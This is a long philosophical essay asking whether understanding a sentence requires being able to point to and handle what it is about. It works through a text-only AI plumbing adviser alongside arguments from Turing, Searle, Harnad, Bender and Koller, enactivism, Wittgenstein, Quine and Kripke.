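# Does understanding a sentence require being able to point to and interact with what it is about? The question and its consequences for AI advisers

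## What does the question ask?

The pointing requirement is the claim that understanding a sentence requires the ability to pick out and interact with the things the sentence is about. The related view that thinking depends on the senses is old. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume as supporters of that view and cites Plato and Descartes as opponents. The dispute has become practical because many people now take advice from computer programs that learned language mostly by processing text.

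The owner of a dripping kitchen tap describes the leak to an AI system that can only read and write text. The system tells the owner to close the shut-off valve under the sink by turning it clockwise, open the tap to drain it, take off the handle, undo the nut beneath and replace the worn washer. The advice is correct and the leak stops. Yet the system could not find or turn the valve, even if the computer running it stood a metre away. Does it understand the sentence "Turn the valve clockwise"? People who accept the pointing requirement say it only behaves as if it did. Their opponents say that finding valves is a separate skill, which a system may lack and still understand the instructions.

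### Reference, grounding and embodiment

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "Paris" and the city. In the reply about the tap, "the shut-off valve under the sink" refers to one particular fitting, if the system's words refer to anything at all. Someone can refer to a thing without being able to find it. A man who doesn't know what a washer looks like can still ask a shop for one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to AI. In their view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of a name traces back to its bearer.

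Grounding is a looser word. It covers whatever connects words, or states inside a system, to things outside language, and writers often leave open which connection they have in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five senses. For the word "valve" they come out like this:

- Referential grounding connects the word to valves themselves.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored sights and movements, such as the look of a small brass handle and the twist of the wrist that closes it.
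- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pipe" and "shut".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same valve, the one under the sink and not the one by the water meter.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, for example a plumbing manual that the system can search.

Relational grounding links words only to other words, so it counts as grounding only in a loose sense. The text-only adviser has plenty of it, and can achieve some communicative grounding by asking questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that when people ask whether a model's output has meaning apart from what readers make of it, they are asking about referential grounding.

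Embodiment is having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that grounding doesn't require a body. They say a program that works among files and web pages can tie its symbols to things in that environment and learn from what happens when it acts there. That would be enough for the word "file", but it is less clear whether it would be enough for "valve", since valves are physical objects outside that environment.

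### Two ways of being competent with a word

Marconi (2003), in *Lexical Competence*, first published in 1997, divides the ability to use words into two parts. Inferential competence is the ability to connect words with other words, as in defining, paraphrasing, drawing consequences and answering questions. The tap adviser shows it when it infers that no water will reach the tap once the valve is shut, or explains what a washer is for. Referential competence, which the text-only adviser lacks, is the ability to connect words with things. It includes naming (saying "valve" when faced with one) and application (picking the valve out from among the pipes when someone says "valve"). Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also count following instructions that involve real objects, such as "bring me the hammer", as referential competence.

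People usually have both competences, in different proportions for different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* gives the example of a zoologist who can say far more about manatees than a layman who has lived among them, but who may be worse at recognising one. Some neurological patients have lost one competence and kept the other. A blog post on Marconi's book, *lexical competence*, says an advantage of the distinction is that anyone can observe whether a speaker reaches for the apple on hearing "apple", whereas reference is a somewhat mysterious relation.

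In these terms, the pointing requirement makes referential competence a condition of understanding. Marconi's distinction does not settle whether that requirement is correct. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, suggests that text-only models know something about meaning, just as a person can know something about what "aardvark" means without being able to point at one. A defender of the requirement can agree but reply that knowing something about a word's meaning is not enough to understand it.

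Millière and Buckner drop the word "understanding" because people disagree about what it covers. Some even include consciousness in it, a view for which they cite John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment. Millière and Buckner rightly set consciousness aside as a different question, since someone can ask whether the adviser grasps what follows from "clockwise" without asking whether the adviser feels anything.

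### Three claims that often run together

Chalmers quotes two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who hold that a system trained only on linguistic form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world". A way of learning, a test and an ability all appear in that one sentence. Each belongs to a different version of the pointing requirement:

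- The constitution claim: being able to pick out and deal with valves is part of what it is to understand "Turn the valve clockwise", much as having three sides is part of being a triangle.
- The acquisition claim: nobody comes to understand the sentence without contact with valves, or with other things from which a learner can work out what a valve is.
- The display claim: only by picking out or handling valves can anyone show that they understand the sentence.

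The constitution claim is false if someone could understand the sentence without ever having had the ability, even if no such person exists. Chalmers argues in this way against a related thesis, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He imagines a being with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. If such a being is possible, the thesis is false at least for arithmetic. Chalmers thinks the argument works equally well against a thesis about sensing and moving together.

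This argument is harder to make for taps. Chalmers allows that a being without senses could not fully master concepts such as red or walking, so the constitution claim might fail for "two" and still hold for "valve". A defender of the claim can also insist that the imagined being does something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and replies that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

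Good performance, however, is not evidence against the constitution claim. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models as having access to the fruits of grounding without the capacity for grounding. Someone who believes that can watch the adviser help people fix many taps without changing their mind.

The acquisition claim is about what causes understanding, so a real learner who came to understand "valve" from words alone would refute it. A broad version of the claim looks plausible for humans. Chalmers knows of no person who lacked every sense from birth, including bodily senses, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Even if he is right about humans, it would not follow that a machine has to develop in the same way, or that the senses remain part of understanding once a person has it.

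The acquisition claim also depends on whose contact with the world is required. The people who wrote the plumbing manuals had handled valves, and *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* traces the regularities that models find in text to the writers' dealings with a shared world. Hardly anyone would deny that somebody had to handle a valve, but people disagree about whether the learner had to.

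A purely verbal test that nothing could pass without understanding would count against the display claim. If no such test exists and the display claim is true, the adviser may still understand, since a system can have a capacity it cannot show. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply to AI the psychologists' distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the way it shows on a given occasion. For example, a child may fail a test only because she did not follow the wording of the question. Passing a pointing test does not prove understanding either. A phone app that draws a box around every valve in view would pass, but nobody would say it understands the instructions about the washer.

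### Ability and use, pointing and handling

A plumber who answers the tap question by telephone doesn't point to or touch anything, but she could, and the pointing requirement concerns only the ability to do so. She therefore meets the requirement and the text-only adviser does not, even if their answers match word for word.

Arguments about the requirement can go wrong by confusing having a capacity with using it. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his sight veiled and his limbs held apart, who would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers observes that the man has the capacity to see and feel but is not using it. The case therefore suggests, at most, that thinking does not depend on using that capacity.

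The question also leaves open when the ability must be present. Chalmers's main version of the thesis about thinking and sensing requires only that the thinker has had the capacity to sense at some time. A stricter version requires it now, although Chalmers counts capacities such as visual imagery, which can remain after sight is lost. If the strict version were applied to pointing without a similar allowance, a plumber who had lost her sight and the use of her hands would no longer understand sentences about valves. That is hard to believe, which gives defenders of the requirement a reason to prefer the version about the past.

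"Pick out and interact with" also combines two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. Someone paralysed from the neck down can look under the sink and say which fitting is the valve, but cannot close it. A blindfolded helper could not find the valve, but can close it once someone places his hand on it. Ostension, explaining a word by pointing to an example, requires only pointing. If pointing is enough, an AI system with a camera may meet the requirement. If understanding also requires handling things, the system will need an arm or some other way to act on them.

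### How a language model learns

The tap adviser is a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. A text-only model never encounters a valve during training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual stages. In pretraining, developers collect text on the scale of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and computes, from the tokens so far, a probability for every token that might come next. After "close the shut-off", it should give "valve" a high probability. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training raises the sum Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the token to predict, k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses and Θ stands for the parameters.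 Finetuning on examples of instructions and good answers then makes the network respond to questions instead of just continuing the text. Preference tuning shifts it towards answers that people like better, often with the help of a second model trained to approximate their judgements. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that a computer can check.

Most leading models of 2026 are multimodal, meaning that they take in images and sometimes sound or video as well as text, and they can use software tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that reads detailed images and can manipulate environments in robotics. The model scored 89.3 percent on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. The owner of the tap could send such a model a photograph of the pipes. The text-only adviser is therefore a limiting case, which is useful because it isolates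 what words can supply without any other contact with the thing.

### Advisers and agents

An adviser is an AI system that only outputs answers or recommendations, which a person then acts on or ignores. An agent takes actions itself, through software or a machine, to pursue a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight", and van Duijn and colleagues add that agents observe the effects of their actions and adapt. For example, an adviser tells the owner to close the valve, while an agent closes it itself, perhaps with a robot arm or by sending a command to a motorised valve it has never seen.

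The same model can be an adviser or an agent, depending on its harness, the name van Duijn and colleagues give to the code around a model that calls it repeatedly, passes its output to tools and feeds back the results. Whether a system is an agent does not depend on whether it has a camera. A multimodal system that circles the valve in the owner's photograph is still an adviser, whereas a text-only program that orders a new washer from an online shop is an agent.

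Some advisers are close to being agents. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model working on the internet with a cooperative human who does only what it directly instructs, such as getting past a website's bot checks. The owner of the tap could end up in much the same role, doing whatever the adviser types, reporting the result and waiting for the next instruction. The system would still be an adviser, since the owner could ignore it, but it would get the valve turned and learn what happened, much as an agent does.

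## Why might words need contact with the things they name?

Anyone who denies that the text-only adviser understands "Turn the valve clockwise" has to explain what contact with valves would add. Computer scientists, philosophers and linguists have offered several explanations, not all of which support the pointing requirement. Some imply that a robot that could find and turn the valve would understand the sentence, while others imply that the robot would understand it no better than the adviser does.

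### Turing's doubt

In 1948 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for the National Physical Laboratory. He considered building a thinking machine by replacing the parts of a man, with television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, and wheels and motors for limbs. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to "roam the countryside". Turing thought this was probably the surest way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow. He proposed starting instead with a brain that had little or no body and looking for subjects that would suit it, such as chess, cryptography and mathematics. He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive subject, but that it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

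Turing did not spell out his reasons, but presumably he was thinking of how children learn. A child learns many words by hearing them while the things they name are in front of her, and she meets new things by moving around. A machine that cannot sense or move cannot learn words that way, so it cannot feasibly learn a language.

The conclusion follows only if there is no other way to learn, and developers have since found one. Text-only models learned to write fluent English and translate it without sense organs or locomotion, though they needed far more machine-readable text than anyone had in 1948. As someone who shares Turing's doubt could point out, these models learned only inferential competence, which is half of what a child learns, and they still cannot pick out a valve. But Turing was judging what engineers could feasibly build. He did not say that a machine that learned a language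 another way would fail to understand it.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, aimed his argument at programs that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a restaurant serves a man a burnt hamburger and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions whether he did. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

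Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch purely by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the second batch a story and the third batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from those of a native speaker. His argument is short:

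1. By following the rules, Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. Searle does not understand any Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument applies to the tap adviser too. A language model works with long lists of numbers instead of a book of rules, but a patient person could do the arithmetic on paper and reach "valve" without knowing what the numbers were for.

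According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rules and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would still understand no Chinese, and he concludes that the system would not either, because it would now be just a part of him.

That last step doesn't follow. A laptop can run a program that imitates a 1980s home computer, and the imitated computer can crash while the laptop keeps working. Similarly, Searle's memorised rules might produce something that understands Chinese even though Searle does not. He objects that the Chinese part of him would know only that one squiggle follows another, but that is exactly what the two sides disagree about. His better objection is that the only reason to believe in this second speaker is that its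 answers are good. He had set out to show that good answers are not enough, and the systems reply gives no independent reason to think they are.

The robot reply brings in something like the pointing requirement. According to this reply, a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about and hammer nails. Searle disagrees, and imagines his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he knows none of this and still only matches shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes his argument as the claim that the added sense organs supply "just more Chinese".

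Searle's argument therefore gives no support to the pointing requirement. If he is right, a robot could find the valve, name it and turn it without understanding anything said about valves. He thinks anyone who offers the robot reply tacitly concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, but is wrong about what else it takes. In his view, understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, which something made of different material might also have. He argues that even copying the pattern in which a Chinese speaker's neurons fire would not be enough. He imagines a man reproducing that pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

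However, Searle's answer to the robot reply has a weakness, because he can memorise the robot's rules but not its camera. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad points out in *Language writ large* (2025) that Searle can take the place of a computer because the same program can run on anything suitable, including a person. Sensing and moving depend on particular physical equipment, so Searle could not become the robot just by following its program. If he used his own eyes instead of the camera, he would see a hamburger when its symbol arrived and might start to learn Chinese. The whole robot might therefore understand something that the man inside it does not. Cameras and arms may then matter to understanding, but this argument doesn't show that they do.

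### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad had given such an argument decades earlier. Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad compares the machine's position to that of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries. Unlike Searle, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, he thought the problem could be solved, and he aimed it only at AI that works by manipulating symbols according to rules, not at neural networks. The reasoning goes as follows:

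1. A definition explains a word only to someone who already understands the words in the definition.
2. A dictionary has a limited number of words, so anyone who keeps looking up the words in its definitions eventually comes back to words already looked up.
3. Therefore, a learner must come to understand some words by another route.
4. That route is learning, through the senses and by acting, to recognise the things that the words name.
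5. Therefore, nobody understands any such words without having had contact of this kind with the things that some of them name.

According to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's remedy is for the learner first to form copies of the patterns that objects produce on the sense organs, and then to reduce these to the features that distinguish one category from others. The names of those categories become the elementary symbols, which the learner combines to build the rest of the language. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra she sees. In 1990 Harnad suggested that a neural network could recognise the categories and a symbol system could combine their names.

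A toy dictionary of seven words shows how many other words a few grounded words can define. Small words such as "what", "does" and "in" do not count, because their role is mainly grammatical.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| water | what flows in a pipe |
| flow | what water does |
| pipe | what water flows in |
| stop | what a valve does to a flow |
| valve | what stops the flow in a pipe |
| tap | a valve on a pipe |
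| leak | a flow that a tap does not stop |

A reader who knows none of the seven words cannot learn them from this dictionary. "Water" is defined using "flow" and "pipe", and both of those are defined using "water". Now suppose that someone shows her water and what it is to stop something. She can work out "flow" from "water", then "pipe" from "water" and "flow", then "valve", "tap" and "leak" in that order. She has learned five words from two, without ever seeing a valve. Knowing "water" and "valve" would also have been enough. One word would not, because the dictionary contains two separate circles of definitions. "Water" and "flow" define each other, and so do "stop" and "valve". The definitions are crude, since water also freezes and evaporates, but real dictionary definitions are approximate too.

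Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, carried out the same exercise on four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They call a word definable from a set U if every word in its definition either belongs to U or is itself definable from U. They call U a grounding set if every word outside U is definable from it. A grounding set must contain at least one word from every circle of definitions.

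They first removed every word that wasn't used to define another word, and repeated this until no such words remained. In the toy dictionary, this removes "leak" and then "tap", leaving five words. They call the remaining words the kernel. They then searched the kernel for the smallest grounding set, which no known method can find quickly for every possible dictionary. They found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries and, after several days of computation, sets that were nearly as small as possible for the two larger ones.

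| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

In every case, at most about 1.5 percent of the words were enough to define all the others. These figures depend on simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order in definitions, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" would have counted as the same definition.

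Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume that the learner grounds the words in a grounding set through the senses and by acting, but their calculation doesn't test this. The result would be the same if the learner were born knowing those words. The smallest sets also aren't made up of words that are easy to teach by pointing. In each of the four dictionaries, more than half of the smallest set comes from a central part of the kernel that they call the core. People learn core words younger and use them more often than other words, but on average core words are no more concrete than the words outside the kernel.

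Harnad himself warns against concluding that a child could ground about a thousand words and get the rest from a dictionary. Lexicographers write for adults, and children learn to deal with many kinds of things before they can name them. In his example, a woman is shipwrecked alone on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous, and she has to learn by trial and error which are safe. Someone who already knew could tell her what to look for, but only in words whose referents she had already learned to recognise.

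Even if Harnad's argument succeeds, the reader of the toy dictionary can understand "valve" without having encountered one, as long as she has had contact with some of the things her other words name. A text-only model has had no contact with anything, so on this view it doesn't understand "valve", "water" or any other word that names something.

In the ordinary Turing test, which Harnad calls T2, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. He prefers a harder test, T3, which matches his theory. In T3, the machine has to pass for a person in what it does as well as what it says, and its words have to fit how it deals with the things they name. A plumbing robot, for example, would have to discuss a leak like a plumber and then fix it. Harnad does not think T3 could show whether the robot has any feeling of understanding, which he treats as a separate and much harder question.

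### Harnad on language models

In much of *Language writ large*, Harnad talks with GPT-4 and tells it that it doesn't understand what it is saying. He argues that a language model's words are "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words are parasitic on the grounding of its lexicographers. A model can still teach its users new words. When the adviser explains what a washer is, the owner of the tap can understand because she has handled rings and felt rubber. In Harnad's view, the word is then grounded for her but not for the adviser.

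He admits that how well these models perform surprised him and that nobody fully understands how they do it without grounding. He tentatively suggests that language on such an enormous scale has regularities of its own that help the models.

The gap in his argument is at step 4. The first three steps show that nobody could learn all their words from definitions, but a language model learns from how people use words in an enormous number of sentences, which might supply something that definitions leave out. Harnad accepts that a learner can pick up the use of a word like "if" from such patterns, but denies that it can do so for "cat", because "cat" has a referent and "if" doesn't. Knowing which things are cats certainly seems to require more than knowing where the word occurs. But lacking that knowledge shows a lack of understanding only if understanding "cat" includes being able to tell which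 things are cats. Supporters of the pointing requirement claim that it does, and opponents deny it.

One could resist step 4 in other ways, for instance by arguing that a speaker might inherit a word's reference from people who have had contact with the thing. Harnad could reply that only people who already knew a language have ever worked out what an unknown text means. When Michael Ventris deciphered the ancient script Linear B in the 1950s, he had no bilingual text, but he knew Greek and a good deal about the world of the people who wrote the tablets. Such cases show that previous contact with the world helps, but not that it is necessary, because every human decipherer has had it.

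### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller present a thought experiment about machines that learn from statistics instead of following rules. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

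Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can get away with a vague compliment, because B has often replied to news in that way. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller say that it would have nothing useful to suggest. Behind the story is an argument about learning:

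1. Meaning links words to something outside language, above all to what speakers intend to communicate.
2. The octopus receives only the words, and so does a language model trained only on text.
3. Nobody can learn a link from data that show only one end of it.
4. Therefore, neither the octopus nor the model learns meaning.

*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) restates the claim that complicated queries would necessarily expose how little the octopus understood. Bender and Koller tried the bear message and some simple arithmetic on GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, and got no useful answers to either.

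Later models have made that part out of date. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it handled only text, but it could already tell someone facing a bear not to run, to look as large as possible and to hold the sticks between themselves and the animal. Today's models do this easily and can also do simple sums. However, Bender and Koller's octopus had overheard only two people, whereas the models had read a great deal of advice about bears. Models might still fail in a sufficiently strange emergency. But if every message that a model handles well is afterwards judged not strange enough, nothing could prove the prediction wrong. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) concludes that the octopus story, used as a test, would have severe drawbacks similar to those of the original Turing test.

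*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". That seems right, because none of the four steps refers to bears or to how well the octopus performs. If meaning is a link to something outside language, and nobody can learn that link from words alone, then a text-only model has not learned meaning even if it gives excellent advice. A critic therefore has to dispute one of the premises.

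Premise 3 is the weakest. People write about the world, so the patterns in their writing partly depend on it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that text therefore carries usable information about the world. A language model and a computer vision model each represent things as lists of numbers. Even when one has learned only from text and the other only from images, a simple mathematical transformation can bring the two sets of numbers into close agreement. The paper takes this to mean that text contains some implicit grounding, and adds that similar results hold for sounds and recordings of brain activity.

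The result is evidence that text contains some information about the things words name, but it doesn't show that the octopus could identify those things. Researchers usually work out the transformation by starting from examples that pair words with matching images, and the octopus has none. It might know roughly how bears relate to sticks and still not know which things those words name.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating "understanding" as a single thing. Text is obviously enough if the word means knowing how the parts of a language fit together, but a learner obviously needs motor skills too if it means being able to act on the words. The paper also argues that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already know something about communication, so it is a poor model of a system that has seen only text. Bender and Koller can accept this point about the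 octopus, since any such knowledge would only make its task easier.

The octopus also differs from a language model in having eyes and eight arms, so it can see and handle many things, including water. But it still can't tell which signal on the cable means "water". Being able to handle things is therefore not enough, because a learner also needs some evidence of which words go with which things. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, as long as those data reflect what the speakers meant. Captioned photographs might be enough for many words, and a system could learn from them without a body. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it counts against learning from text alone and doesn't show that a learner must be able to handle things.

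### Bodies with something at stake

In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann think that the whole discussion starts from a mistaken picture of language. They work in the enactive approach to cognitive science, which treats thinking as something living creatures do in their dealings with their surroundings. They see language as a way of acting, for which they prefer the verb "languaging", rather than a collection of sentences that a large enough dataset could capture. They argue that languaging requires a living body and taking part in a shared activity with others, and that it is precarious because speakers can fail, lose face or come to harm. Language models have no such body, don't take part in this sense and have nothing to lose, so Birhane and McGann conclude that present models cannot be linguistic agents in the way humans are.

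Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the disguised vocabulary, such as "unalive" for "kill", that people use on websites where software removes or hides posts on certain subjects. People invent these words because they want to reach one another and could be prevented from doing so, and they change the words again when the software starts to detect them. A model can learn what "unalive" means from existing posts, but Birhane and McGann argue that it never faced the risk that led people to invent the word.

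Turing wrote that even the roaming robot he imagined would have "no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. This limitation is central to the enactive approach, which holds that nothing can matter to a system that has no needs. Sugar, for example, is food only to a creature that has to eat.

But Birhane and McGann's conclusion is about taking part in language, and a person can understand a sentence without taking part in anything. A plumber reading a repair manual for a boiler scrapped eighty years ago has nothing at stake, and whoever wrote the manual is probably dead. She still understands "Turn the valve clockwise". An enactivist can reply that she brings to the manual a lifetime as a vulnerable creature among other people. That is true of every human reader, so human cases cannot show whether vulnerability is part of understanding or only part of how people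 come to understand. Having needs would also help explain why a leak matters to someone, but it is less clear why a person would have to have needs to know what "leak" means.

If the enactivists are right, a camera and an arm would not be enough for the tap adviser. It could find and turn the valve, but whether the kitchen flooded still wouldn't matter to it.

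## Is pointing what connects a word to a thing?

The twentieth-century philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and W. V. Quine argued that pointing to a thing while saying a word leaves open what the word means. On their view, a father who shows his daughter the fitting under the sink and says "valve" hasn't settled what "valve" means, even though he seems to have connected the word to the thing. If they were right, someone could pick out everything a word names and still mean something else by it.

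### What a pointing finger leaves open

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone defining "two" by pointing at two nuts. The learner might think "two" names that particular group of nuts. Similarly, the daughter might think "valve" means brass, or the handle, or the state of being shut. Her father could say "this fitting is a valve", but that helps only if she already understands "fitting". Wittgenstein concluded that pointing explains a word to someone who already knows what kind of role the word has in the language.

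In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, one of them says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, still attached, and a rabbit stage, a brief stretch of a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at one of these points at all of them, and pointing at more rabbits doesn't help. The linguist could point to the ears, then to a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But he has to ask in the local language, and the phrase he translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs with". The answer could therefore be yes whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". Quine thought no amount of evidence from behaviour could settle which of these the word refers to.

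Children do learn what "rabbit" means. They follow the speaker's gaze and tend to assume that a new noun names a whole object. Few people therefore believe that "rabbit" has no definite meaning, but pointing needs help from the learner's expectations or from other words. The difference between a rabbit and a rabbit stage appears only in what follows from a sentence. The animal that ran past yesterday and the one in the trap today may be a single gavagai if the word means rabbit, but they must be two if it means rabbit stage. Drawing this distinction requires the ability to make inferences, which a text-only model has. This does not show that inference could replace pointing, since here it only chooses among candidates that pointing has supplied.

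### Things nobody can point to

Many sentences are about things that nobody can pick out at all, or can pick out only in a roundabout way.

| Sentence | Why nobody can simply point | What a learner can start from |
|---|---|---|
| Seven is a prime number. | Numbers have no location. | Counting objects one at a time |
| Napoleon lost at Waterloo. | He died in 1821. | Living people, portraits, battlefields |
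| Electrons have a negative charge. | They are far too small to see. | Sparks, and the readings of instruments |
| Next year will be dry. | It has not happened yet. | Past years, and days without rain |

If understanding a sentence required being able to pick out and interact with everything it is about, historians would not understand sentences about Napoleon and nobody would understand arithmetic. That is absurd, so the requirement is false in this strict form. Electrons are an easier case for its defenders, because physicists steer beams of them with magnets, which is surely a way of interacting with them. The number seven is the hardest, because nobody could interact with it even in principle.

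Defenders of the requirement can reply that such words are grounded indirectly, just as Harnad's reader of the dictionary could learn "valve" from "water" and "stop". On this view, a speaker connects "Napoleon" to "man", "army" and "France", and "next year" to the years she has lived through. The requirement is then only that she can pick out some things and connect her other words to those.

Under the modest version, the historian can understand sentences about Napoleon, but the text-only adviser still can't. However, this version no longer requires a speaker to be able to pick out what the sentence itself is about. Numbers are also still a problem for it. A child may learn what seven is by counting spoons, but she can't learn from any collection of spoons that the numbers never end. She learns that from the rule that one can always add one more, which applies beyond anything she has counted.

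### Are the senses any closer to the thing?

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that the senses ground words in the way this reply assumes. In his short story *Meaningful*, on Slate Star Codex, two children read a sentence by an AI about boys who splash each other until they are sopping wet. One child is impressed, thinking the AI has come to understand water by reading. The other says it knows only how the words "water", "splash" and "wet" go together, not what water looks like or how it feels to be wet.

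Two chemists are watching. One says the children don't understand water either, since neither knows that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. In this chemist's view, a child knows only relations between sensations. She knows that a clear, shiny look goes with a cold, wet feeling and a refreshing taste, and that she will be miserable if someone throws a bucket of the shiny stuff at her. The other chemist wonders what chemists themselves understand, since there may be levels of reality below chemistry. Two angels then discuss the chemists, who lack a concept that no human language can express. In the last scene, God sits alone, admiring the pretty patterns made by a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules.

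In the comments, a reader proposed something close to the pointing requirement: a computer knows what a word means if and only if it can do something non-linguistic that fits the word, such as picking out a picture that someone describes. Alexander replied that he had meant the story as an argument against this. He accepts that a system can match words with pictures, but denies that this grounds the words in "the Real Thing". In his view, language, sensations and chemistry are separate bodies of knowledge with partly matching structures. One can understand each in its own terms and see how they match, but none is the reality that gives the others their meaning. If the AI doesn't understand water because it knows only relations between words, then the child, who knows only relations between sensations, doesn't understand water either. But the child does understand it, so this objection to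 the AI fails.

Another reader objected that a machine misses something if it doesn't realise that language describes anything. He gave the example of GPT-2. A person who reads a textbook on addition takes it as instructions for adding, but GPT-2, he said, treated the book only as more English to imitate, and would have learned nothing about adding from a book without worked sums. Later models have much less of this weakness, and can often carry out an unfamiliar procedure from a written description.

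However, the objection doesn't depend on GPT-2. A set of relations doesn't determine what it is about, just as an unlabelled floor plan fits every house with the same layout. A plan is of one particular house if a surveyor drew it by measuring that house. Similarly, a child's sensations are connected to water because water causes them. Alexander compares what the child and the AI know, but leaves out where their knowledge came from. If the connection depends on what caused that knowledge, the AI's words may have a suitable cause too, because the people who wrote its training text had experienced water.

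### Reference borrowed from other people

The philosopher Saul Kripke made causes central to the theory of reference in lectures he gave in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He was arguing against the theory that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* illustrates his point with a student called Luke. All Luke has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. If the description theory were correct, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and Luke would be right when he repeated the claim. But he would plainly be saying something false about Peano.

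Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides Kripke's alternative into two parts. First, someone names a thing, either in its presence or by describing it. Then other people pick up the name and pass it on, each meaning to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Kripke imagines a man who hears about Richard Feynman in the marketplace. The man knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, and would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. He still refers to Feynman, because a chain of speakers connects him to Feynman. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to their pet aardvark starts a new chain.

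In this account, pointing has a place only at the beginning of a chain, and a description can replace it there. Kripke gives the example of Neptune. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets. If he named it before anyone had seen it, he could not have pointed to it when he did.

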